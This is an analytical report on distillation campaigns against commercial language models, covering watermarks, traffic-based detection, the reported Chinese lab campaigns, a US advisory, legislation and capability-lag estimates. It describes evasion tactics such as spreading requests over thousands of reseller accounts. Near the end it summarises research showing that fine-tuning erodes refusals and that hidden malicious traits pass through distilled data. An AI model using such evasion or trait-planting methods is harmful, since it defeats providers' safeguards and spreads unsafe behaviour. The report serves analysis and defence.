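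Newer work tries to make defences less disruptive for readers. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (October 2026) argues that a defence should keep traces fluent and usable as well as keeping the answers correct. Measuring accuracy alone can miss serious problems. For example, one trace that Allouah and colleagues reproduce starts sensibly and then repeats the word "raiding" line after line.

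### Watermarks and suspicious traffic

A watermark may help to prove copying, though it doesn't prevent it. In *Protecting Intellectual Property of Language Generation APIs with Lexical Watermark*, He, Xu and colleagues (2021) made a translation service always use one secretly chosen spelling, American or British, for each word on a list. A copy trained on its output followed the secret choices every time. Translation quality fell only from 30.3 to 29.8 on a standard scale. When the watermark used synonyms instead of spellings, the copy matched 87% of the time. The method still worked when less than 10% of the copier's training data carried the watermark.

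The secret list splits about evenly between the two spellings, so a model that writes only American English and wasn't copied from the service should match about half of it. If each word independently has a 50% chance of matching, the chance that 20 words all match, or all fail to match, is 2 × 0.5²⁰, or about one in 500,000. This calculation requires 20 different words, because an American English model that writes "color" 20 times will match every time if the service chose that spelling, even if the model wasn't copied.

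Krishna and colleagues tried another kind of watermark, in which the service gives wrong answers to a tiny share of queries and later checks whether a suspected copy repeats them. It caught naive copiers but not those who adapted to it. Javaheri and colleagues note that rephrasing often destroys watermarks that rely on patterns in wording. Zhang and colleagues consider it an open question whether a watermark would survive their reconstruction of hidden reasoning.

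A provider can stop copying in progress only if it recognises the copying in its traffic. Krishna and colleagues tested a filter for unnatural queries, but it again failed against copiers who adapted. Because someone distilling a language model can ask ordinary questions, *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* describes a detector that combines weak signals from many requests.

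Suppose a filter flags 1% of ordinary requests and 2% of a copier's. One flag is very weak evidence of copying. But an account that sends 10,000 requests should get about 100 flags, give or take 20, if its requests are ordinary, and about 200 if it belongs to the copier. If the copier spreads those requests over 1,000 accounts, each sends only ten and will usually get no flags.

The provider then has to work out which accounts belong together. Carlini and colleagues warn that pooling all customers' queries to do this creates privacy risks. Javaheri and colleagues think that examining related queries together is still the most promising defence, but that providers probably detect real campaigns only afterwards. No monitoring will catch a copier who trains on conversations that other users have published, as Gudibande and colleagues did.

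## Reported distillation campaigns against commercial models

AI companies say Chinese developers have copied their models on a far larger scale than any of these experiments. Zhang and colleagues bought 10,000 answers from OpenAI, while Anthropic says operators linked to Alibaba had 151 million exchanges with its Claude models in three months. Nearly all such figures come from the accusers' own records, which outsiders can't inspect. The figures are also counts of requests, which are a poor measure of what a rival's model learned.

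### The first accusations

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), OpenAI has drawn attention to distillation campaigns since early 2025, around the time DeepSeek released R1. Just Security reports that in February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers. Google's threat researchers described similar attempts against its Gemini models that month.

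On 23 February, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese labs: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs used resellers, which spread the requests over about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' traffic with other customers' requests.

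The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which makes copying hard to spot one account at a time. With the filter that flags 1% of ordinary requests and 2% of a copier's, roughly 2% of ordinary accounts of that size would get at least as many flags as a typical copier's account. A provider with a million such ordinary accounts would get about 20,000 false alarms.

Anthropic therefore looked for links between accounts, such as shared payment methods and synchronised timing. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. This would be strong evidence in court, where the other side could examine it, but so far the public has only Anthropic's description of it.

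All three labs wanted Claude's more advanced skills, such as coding and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide for reinforcement learning. A student model trained this way learns from Claude's grades rather than by imitating its answers.

### How MiniMax reacted to a new model

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic could therefore compare the traffic with MiniMax's public product plans and see how the lab responded to the release of a new Claude model. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new Claude model within 24 hours.

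In the software cases, a new version usually helped the defender, because crackers and cheat makers had to redo much of their work. A new Claude model instead helped MiniMax, because it could distill a better model through an interface it already knew. The questions MiniMax had already prepared were presumably just as useful for the new model.

The 24 hours measure how soon MiniMax began collecting answers, not how soon it matched the new model. Training and testing take much longer, and Anthropic didn't say how well MiniMax's finished model performed. Still, the case suggests that a developer can't count on any delay before collection starts. If a rival needs one month to collect answers and two months to train on them, it can release its copy three months after the original. If the developer sells the new model only to verified customers for the first two months and the rival can't get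 access, the copy arrives after five months.

That would cost the developer two months of sales to everyone else, but there is some evidence that it works. In September Anthropic reported attacks only on models that anyone could buy, and none on Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public.

### Checking the Alibaba figures

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic wrote to US senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren about operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab. The letter described more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Anthropic called this the largest known attack of its kind on the company, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (AsiaOne, 2026).

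Anthropic's September report gives a much larger figure for Alibaba and accuses seven labs in all:

| Lab | Period counted (2026) | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
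| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| SenseTime | – | No count | – |
| MiniMax | – | No count | – |

The June and September figures for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. If the June count was complete, at most 28.8 million of the 151 million exchanges took place before 6 June. At least 122 million therefore took place in the remaining 56 days, an average of about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the period covered by the letter. This average is consistent with the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic reports.

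Either Alibaba's traffic more than tripled after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later found a lot of traffic it had missed. Better detection may also explain some of the increase in DeepSeek's count, which went from 150,000 in the February disclosure to 12.1 million in two weeks of July.

Assigning traffic to one company is also hard. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several labs bought access from the same resellers. If Anthropic sorted requests partly by account, it may have attributed some to the wrong lab.

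Many exchanges had uses besides supplying answers for training. Most of Zhipu's cleaned up text it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the results for training. According to Anthropic, the forwarded requests included confidential material such as working passwords, and the customers probably did not know where it was going.

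Anthropic says SenseTime got training data by buying records of other people's Claude conversations from data vendors. The 2023 imitation study similarly used ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Banning accounts does not stop a company from training on answers that have already been saved and sold.

### The advisory from three US agencies

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also claim that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies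 develop AI.

The agencies infer this from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, which isn't enough evidence. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion tokens of answers from American models would be less than 0.1% of the total. But a small share can matter a lot. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 10,000 reasoning traces raised a student model's exam score by half. Only the labs could test this directly, by training the same model with and without the distilled data.

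The advisory also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the true cost of the distilled data. Adding the price of the answers probably wouldn't change the figure much, since ten billion tokens at $15 per million cost $150,000, or about 3% of $5.6 million. The agencies have a better argument if they mean what DeepSeek would have spent to produce data of that quality itself. DeepSeek had already said that its figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research.

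The list of models that DeepSeek supposedly used is the weakest part of the document. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled them between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but most of them came out after the original versions of both. Later versions explain part of the mismatch:

| US models on the list | Released | Earliest DeepSeek version that could have used them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025) |
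| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324 (March 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 previews | Spring 2025 | R1-0528 (May 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Late May 2025 | R1-0528, if DeepSeek needed less than a week |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, if DeepSeek needed about two weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | End of September 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

DeepSeek kept the names R1 and V3 for updated models. For example, the US standards agency NIST (2025) tested an update called R1-0528. If "V3" includes V3.1 and V3.2, DeepSeek could have used every model in the table. But the dates would still be wrong, because nobody could have distilled GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025. The most likely explanation is that the agencies merged evidence from several periods and gave the wrong end date.

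The mistake matters because the advisory describes R1 as a model from early 2025, the version that surprised the industry with its low cost. For that version, the list supports only the claim that DeepSeek used GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly a small GPT-4 model that the agencies name imprecisely. The list doesn't include o1, the reasoning model OpenAI was selling when R1 appeared, which would have been the obvious American source for R1's reasoning. DeepSeek may have distilled o1 anyway, but the advisory offers no evidence of this.

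Moonshot's list has problems too. It includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes, so anyone can run it without an OpenAI account. It also counts one Google image model twice, under its official name and its nickname, Nano Banana. More seriously, the agencies say Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, but Anthropic's report, published the same month, mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or a stronger model, and that case is Zhipu's. The agencies may have had evidence from cloud companies or intelligence sources that Anthropic lacked, but they don't say so.

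None of this shows that the companies are innocent. The advisory is good evidence that the agencies believe distillation is widespread, but it does little to establish which American model contributed to which Chinese one.

### Denials and objections

The accused companies have said little in public. Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when the paper reported on the June letter, and neither Moonshot nor Z.ai immediately responded to Reuters in November. The Chinese Embassy in Washington denied the earlier accusations and told reporters that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar.

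Chinese officials took a softer line in private. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments, according to a US official quoted by Reuters in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

Their defence is partly right, since distillation is common and often openly documented. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from o1, translating them with another OpenAI model and building 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model further. Someone running a covert operation would be unlikely to publish the method. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation is attractive because a team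 pays for a difficult answer once and can then train on it as often as it likes.

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington policy group SCSP, accepts that distillation is ordinary and objects only to unauthorised copying that relies on deception. This distinction is reasonable, but it treats the false accounts as the offence and says little about the copying itself. A lab that openly bought the same answers under its own name could train an equally good student model, and it would break its supplier's terms of use without deceiving anyone.

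The accusers also have money and policy at stake. In its February disclosure, Anthropic argued that distillation strengthened the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. It called for tighter controls again in July, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, Osmonbekov (2026) asked how well it could defend its lead against China.

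Anthropic has reasons both to publicize distillation and to play it down. Blaming distillation makes Chinese progress look less original, which helps the company's case for chip controls. But admitting that one rival collected 151 million exchanges in three months may worry investors who are paying for a lead over competitors.

Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, told Global Times in June that the accusation against Alibaba was a way to "kick away the ladder" and stop China from climbing (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime as well. Critics can also point to Anthropic's own training data. Fortune (2026) compared Anthropic's complaint with the $1.5 billion the company agreed to pay authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. The comparison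 may embarrass Anthropic, but it is irrelevant to whether the labs used false accounts.

The most useful independent evidence comes from the Chinese side. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Reuters report from 26 November in which a person familiar with Moonshot said that new safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed the company's work, so it had started distilling models from Google and Meta. The source is anonymous and may be wrong, but someone close to Moonshot has no obvious reason to invent a story that supports Anthropic.

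### What the counts leave out

Even if every figure is accurate, exchange counts don't show what the labs learned. An exchange may be a one-line question or a single step in a long programming task. If a task takes 50 steps, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges amount to about three million tasks. Some will be duplicates or failures. In one trial, a lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests designed to reveal its reasoning, and Anthropic says the vast majority failed.

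A campaign with few exchanges may still be effective. The smallest campaign Anthropic reported in February was DeepSeek's, with 150,000 exchanges, which is fifteen times the number of examples in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the labs collected.

It is harder to say how much of China's progress is due to distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. SCSP, which supports a tougher American response, concedes that benchmark scores can't show how much Chinese engineers achieved themselves and how much they copied.

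### What providers have changed

*Identity checks.* In February Anthropic said it had tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types of account the resellers had abused most. When it now sees signs of resale or use from a country it doesn't serve, it can demand proof of identity and ban accounts that don't provide it. It also tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts before acting, because banning them one by one achieves little. Even banning a large group may not stop a campaign. When Anthropic shut down one set of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another set.

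A lab that spreads its requests over several AI companies and cloud services may look unremarkable to each of them. Anthropic shares technical clues about campaigns with other AI labs, cloud companies and the authorities, and says that reports from other companies helped confirm some of its February findings. The US agencies want providers to share more of this information and compare activity across platforms, but those providers are also competitors.

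Anthropic makes some changes for every customer to protect the reasoning traces that made distillation much more effective after 2024. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning before responding, so that saved conversations are less useful for training. Starting with Fable 5.1, new API accounts also can't edit the earlier part of a conversation on which Claude's reasoning depends. This restriction also affects honest developers, who may have good reasons to edit a conversation.

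The three agencies recommend going further and subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers. This spares most customers, but an honest customer whom the provider wrongly suspects would get worse answers without knowing why. Copiers may also notice, since the advisory says Chinese labs test the quality of what they collect to detect such measures. In Javaheri and colleagues' experiments, further training repaired most of the damage unless the altered answers were nearly useless.

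There are signs that the new defences work. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's computer security skills. Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results, and Zhipu's employees switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they considered those less protected. Moonshot's move to Google and Meta fits this pattern. This is a success for the company under attack, but it may be only a partial one for American AI companies as a group, since a copier can use the best model that remains poorly protected.

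Copying may have become slower. Z.ai planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and missed the date. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, quotes one source who blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. The same week, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model and says can match much larger ones. If distillation were the core of Z.ai's work, as the US agencies claim, we'd expect roughly this pattern when access gets harder. But a company that used distillation only to speed up its own research would also run late, so the delay doesn't show how much Z.ai depends on it.

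### Terms of use, laws and sanctions

Reuters notes that distillation isn't illegal in itself. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms do the same unless Anthropic gives permission. These terms are private contracts, and a provider can close the account of a customer who breaks them, but it is much harder to collect damages from a foreign company that signed up through a reseller under a false name.

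American criminal and trade-secret law is poorly suited to distillation. 虎嗅网's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, explains that prosecutors could treat false accounts as computer fraud but would struggle to reach suspects abroad. A company suing for trade-secret theft would have to link particular answers to a rival's later abilities, and counts of exchanges can't establish that link. Denuvo's suit against voices38 requires no comparable proof of copying.

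The White House first responded formally in April 2026, when its science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign actors of "industrial-scale" campaigns in a memo (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). A week earlier, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, a House committee had reported that Chinese users were keeping their access through intermediaries even after American labs tightened their rules. After the memo, the State Department told its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that any of this would frighten Chinese labs, and the counts for May to July suggest he was right.

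Congress has considered stronger measures. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would use export controls and sanctions against foreign companies that distil American models, and would publish a list of offenders. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it without opposition. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the main objections. The bill relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, so a company could change who faces federal sanctions by rewriting its own contract. It would also let the government name offenders on weak evidence, perhaps mostly the AI companies' own disclosures. Critics want it to cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic copying, and to require a public summary of the evidence in each case.

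The article on 虎嗅网 said in early July that the full House had passed the bill, but the Taiwanese report, nearly three weeks later, mentioned only the committee's approval. The bill clearly hadn't become law by 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass it. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a smaller bipartisan bill from October, which would have the government's standards agency write guidance on defending against distillation. Either bill will have to start again if it hasn't become law when the present Congress ends in early January 2027.

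The US could penalise the accused labs without a new law by adding them to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to listed organisations. It had not listed any of them for distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), and Hansen was still calling for such listings a month later. The US listed Zhipu for other reasons in January 2025, but Zhipu was still collecting Claude's answers in the summer of 2026, which suggests that listing alone wouldn't stop a campaign.

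The measure with the most immediate effect restricts computing power rather than distillation. Since 19 November, data centres outside the US have needed an American licence to give Chinese AI companies more than a set amount of computing power from advanced US chips. A lab needs that power to train a student model, however it got the answers it trains on. Moonshot, which rents computers abroad, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access completely. Z.ai is less exposed because it has begun to use its own data centre with Chinese chips, but the rule could still delay GLM-5.5 into 2027.

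## How close copied models come, and how soon

A developer whose model is being copied needs to know how soon a rival will offer one that does the same work about as well. The capability lag measures this, so it is the nearest AI counterpart to a protection lifetime. The developer can't work out the lag from the number of answers the rival collected.

The comparison with cracked games is imperfect, because a cracked game is the original game, while a rival's model is a separate product whose developer may have caught up through its own research. A short lag therefore doesn't prove copying. The two models may also match only on the abilities that somebody tested. The lag is usually measured from the day the leading model went on sale, though its developer may already have been using it for months.

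### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Single tests are no good for tracking the lag over several years. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that they tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that all the leading models score close to the maximum. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines results from dozens of tests. Each model gets an ability *C*, and each test gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. Epoch looks for the values that best fit all the known results under the formula

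expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

On a hypothetical test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ability of 150 should score 50%, and one with an ability of 155 should score 73%. On an easier test with a difficulty of 130 and the same slope, the two models should score 98% and 99%, so the five-point difference in ability would be hard to see.

The index's scale has no natural zero, so Epoch set it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Two models with the same score can still be good at different things, because the index reduces all their abilities to one number.

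### The gap between American and Chinese models

In October 2026 SCSP published estimates of the gaps between the best American and Chinese models, which it had made by eye from an Epoch AI chart. The table compares them with gaps calculated from the scores Epoch used in its September 2026 analysis.

| Date | SCSP's gap, in points | Gap from Epoch's scores | Best American and Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
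| September 2023 | 26 | 24, then 14 | GPT-4; InternLM-7B, then Qwen-14B |
| January 2025 | 3 | 3 | o1; DeepSeek-R1 |
| November 2025 | 9 | 7 | Gemini 3 Pro; Kimi K2 Thinking |
| July 2026 | 5 (163 against 158) | 5 | Claude Fable 5; Kimi K3 |

The starting gap of 26 points exaggerates how far Chinese companies had to catch up, because they had released only small models by early September 2023. The gap shrank by ten points before the end of that month. It was about three points when DeepSeek released R1 and again in late July 2025, but OpenAI's release of GPT-5 that August widened it to five.

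Epoch's scores run to 13 August 2026. By then no Chinese model had passed Kimi K3 and no American one had passed Fable 5, so the gap was still five points. Companies in both countries have released newer models since.

### From points to months

According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A gap in points can therefore be converted into time:

lag in months ≈ 12 × gap ÷ 14.

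Five points correspond to 4.3 months, and the gap between release dates is nearly the same. GPT-5.4 Pro, the first American model to score higher than Kimi K3, came out on 5 March 2026, 133 days (4.4 months) before K3.

Such close agreement is partly luck, as the same check on other Chinese models shows:

| Chinese model | Points behind on release | Lag by the formula | Time since an American model first scored higher |
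|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 3.0 | 2.5 months | 1.1 months (o1) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 4.2 | 3.6 months | 6.7 months (o3) |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 10.5 | 9.0 months | 6.9 months (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 5.2 | 4.4 months | 4.4 months (GPT-5.4 Pro) |

The formula assumes steady progress, but the best American score rose unevenly. It rose by only about three points between April and October 2025, so Kimi K2 Thinking's four-point gap to the leader represented more than half a year. The score then rose by more than nine points between November 2025 and June 2026, so the formula overstated GLM-5.2's lag.

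The scores are uncertain too. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. An American model had passed the bottom of that range seven months earlier, and one had passed the top less than three months earlier. "About four months" is a fair summary of the lag, but a change of a month or two is too small to read much into.

Measuring the lag on the day a rival model is released also makes it look shorter than it usually is. By 13 August, K3's lag behind GPT-5.4 Pro, measured by release date, had grown to 5.3 months, although the gap in points hadn't changed. Averaging the lag over every day in a period avoids this problem.

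### How far open-weight models trail

An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download the weights. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so comparisons between open and closed models largely overlap with comparisons between China and the US.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by an average of four months, or eight points, between January and late May 2026. Eight points convert to almost seven months, and much of the discrepancy comes from Epoch's generous definition of catching up. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from resampled test results and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations, so an open model that is probably worse can count as equal. When Epoch required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months. An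 earlier Epoch comparison put Chinese models an average of seven months behind American ones from 2023 to late 2025, with a range of four to 14 months.

Open models may trail closed ones by more than six months. Epoch notes that developers of closed models don't always release their strongest ones, and that open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions nobody can train on. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

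GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, shows how much the answer depends on who measures and what they test:

| Measure | American model it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim for coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Two months or less |
| Artificial Analysis's general index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| US government tests of cyber skills | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
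| US government tests of overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch's index | Just below Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 months |

The comparison on Artificial Analysis's index comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). The government results and Z.ai's claim come from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). GLM-5.2 was about level with Claude Opus 4.8 on GPQA, a public set of hard science questions, scoring 91.4% against 90.9%. It was well behind on CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, scoring 41.7% against 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5.

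Developers' own test results can give the same impression. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted the results Moonshot published for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests and Claude Fable 5 on 12, but scored about four points below Sol on Epoch's index.

More recent estimates cover particular skills. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity in October and about seven months for a visual reasoning test in September. The two cybersecurity estimates use different tests and models, so they don't show that the lag grew over the summer.

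A large gap on one test doesn't always reflect a gap between countries or between open and closed models. On a hard coding test in *DAYJOB*, a set of tests from Surge AI, which sells training data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 16.7%. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a closed American model, scored only 16.1%.

### How much of the catching up is distillation?

American officials think distillation plays a large role, and the three agencies that issued the September advisory called it the core of how the accused companies develop AI. The technology analyst Ben Thompson thinks it is becoming more important, because labs can use a strong model during reinforcement learning as well as to collect example answers.

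Lambert disagrees with Thompson in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. Lambert argues that distillation helps most when a model moves into a new field, by providing perhaps a million examples of good answers to start from. The developer then has to do extensive reinforcement learning. Since reinforcement learning now accounts for more of the final performance, Lambert expects distillation to matter less. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, similarly calls distillation a useful way to start reasoning training but far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

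It is hard to settle this by assigning each stage a percentage of the gain, because the two stages work best together, as in Javaheri and colleagues' experiments, and removing either could eliminate most of the gain.

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho examines how much computing distillation saves. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Ho's weak guess is that distillation makes training several times more efficient, which wouldn't close a tenfold gap. If it made training three times as efficient, for example, a lab with a tenth of the computing would still be at a disadvantage of about 3.3 to one.

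Ho calls the evidence for this patchy. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen models, the implied saving ranged from several-fold on science questions to a hundredfold or more on mathematics. Small distilled models also scored much lower than R1. On GPQA, R1 scored 71.5%, the distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 62.1%, and the one with 7 billion scored 49.1%.

Once rivals know that something is possible, they can catch up quickly without training on another model's answers. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, and several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Open models now trail closed ones by about as long, so a six-month lag is not by itself evidence that a lab distilled another model.

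Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training it on the best outputs of Claude Fable 5. Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks that distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable, explains part of K3's capability but nowhere near all of it. Lambert thinks Fable probably didn't contribute, because it came out only 37 days before K3. That would be enough time to collect answers and add them to a late stage of training, but hardly enough to build a model around them.

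Zvi also points out that K3 is very large, with 2.8 trillion weights, and that its preliminary index score is exactly on the existing Chinese trend. This is evidence against a sudden boost from Fable, but weaker evidence against distillation in general, because labs that had been distilling all along would already have raised the trend. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, told DW that K3's success owed a lot to talent, infrastructure and resources.

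Weak cyber skills aren't a reliable sign that a model was copied. On a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation from Claude would produce this result, since Anthropic's filters block advanced requests of this kind and a copier would collect few useful answers. The filters may have shaped K3. But Anthropic has also accused Z.ai of distilling Claude, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is stronger in cyber skills than in overall ability. CAISI placed its cyber skills level with a model from February 2026 and its overall ability level with one from December 2025.

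The timing of the campaigns also doesn't show whether distillation narrowed the gap. The gap on Epoch's index was about three points in January 2025 and between five and 11 from May to July 2026, when the reported campaigns were biggest. But the 2026 gap might have been even larger without distillation.

A better test would be what happens when labs lose access to the models they distill. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent labs most, since big technology companies have plenty of their own data. Stronger defences reportedly slowed Moonshot and Z.ai in November, but the US restricted Chinese companies' access to computing abroad in the same month. If the two labs' next models arrive late, it will be hard to tell which measure caused the delay.

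### Can a copy overtake the original?

The White House memo of April 2026 also said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on selected tests. Results on private tests partly support this. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that the claim no longer always holds, citing GLM-5.1's cybersecurity skills as a counterexample.

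Distillation doesn't prevent a student model from surpassing its teacher. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of Opus, Anthropic's larger model, and attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus within the company. A student can also learn from several teachers and then improve through reinforcement learning. The accused labs haven't overtaken the American leaders on Epoch's index, but they also have far less computing power.

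### What a copy inherits

Distillation can transfer habits as well as skills. Lambert explains that some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude because their training text contained such introductions. Refusals could spread the same way if the copier leaves them in the training data.

The evidence is mixed on whether copied models inherit the original's restraint. In the 2023 imitation study, copies of ChatGPT wrote less toxic text than the models they had started from, so they had picked up some of its restraint. But *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes an open model that already refused harmful requests. After the researchers trained it on harmless instructions and an OpenAI model's answers to them, the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from under 1% to about 16%. Training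 on another model's ordinary answers can therefore weaken the refusals a model already had.

Models can also pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain sequence, then trained a second copy of the same starting model on the rest. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. When the numbers came from a model that earlier training had made malicious, the copy trained on them gave harmful answers to about one neutral question in ten.

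The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different starting models. Cloud and colleagues helped explain why by proving that, when the two start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher and generally moves it closer. The hidden signal depends on the internal structure the two models share, so it has little effect on a model built differently.

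A Chinese lab that trains its own model on Claude's answers doesn't start from Claude's weights, so it shouldn't expect its model to pick up Claude's hidden traits this way, good or bad. The risk is greater for a company that distils one of its own models into another version of the same model. Traits visible in the text, such as refusals or a false name, can still pass between unrelated models.

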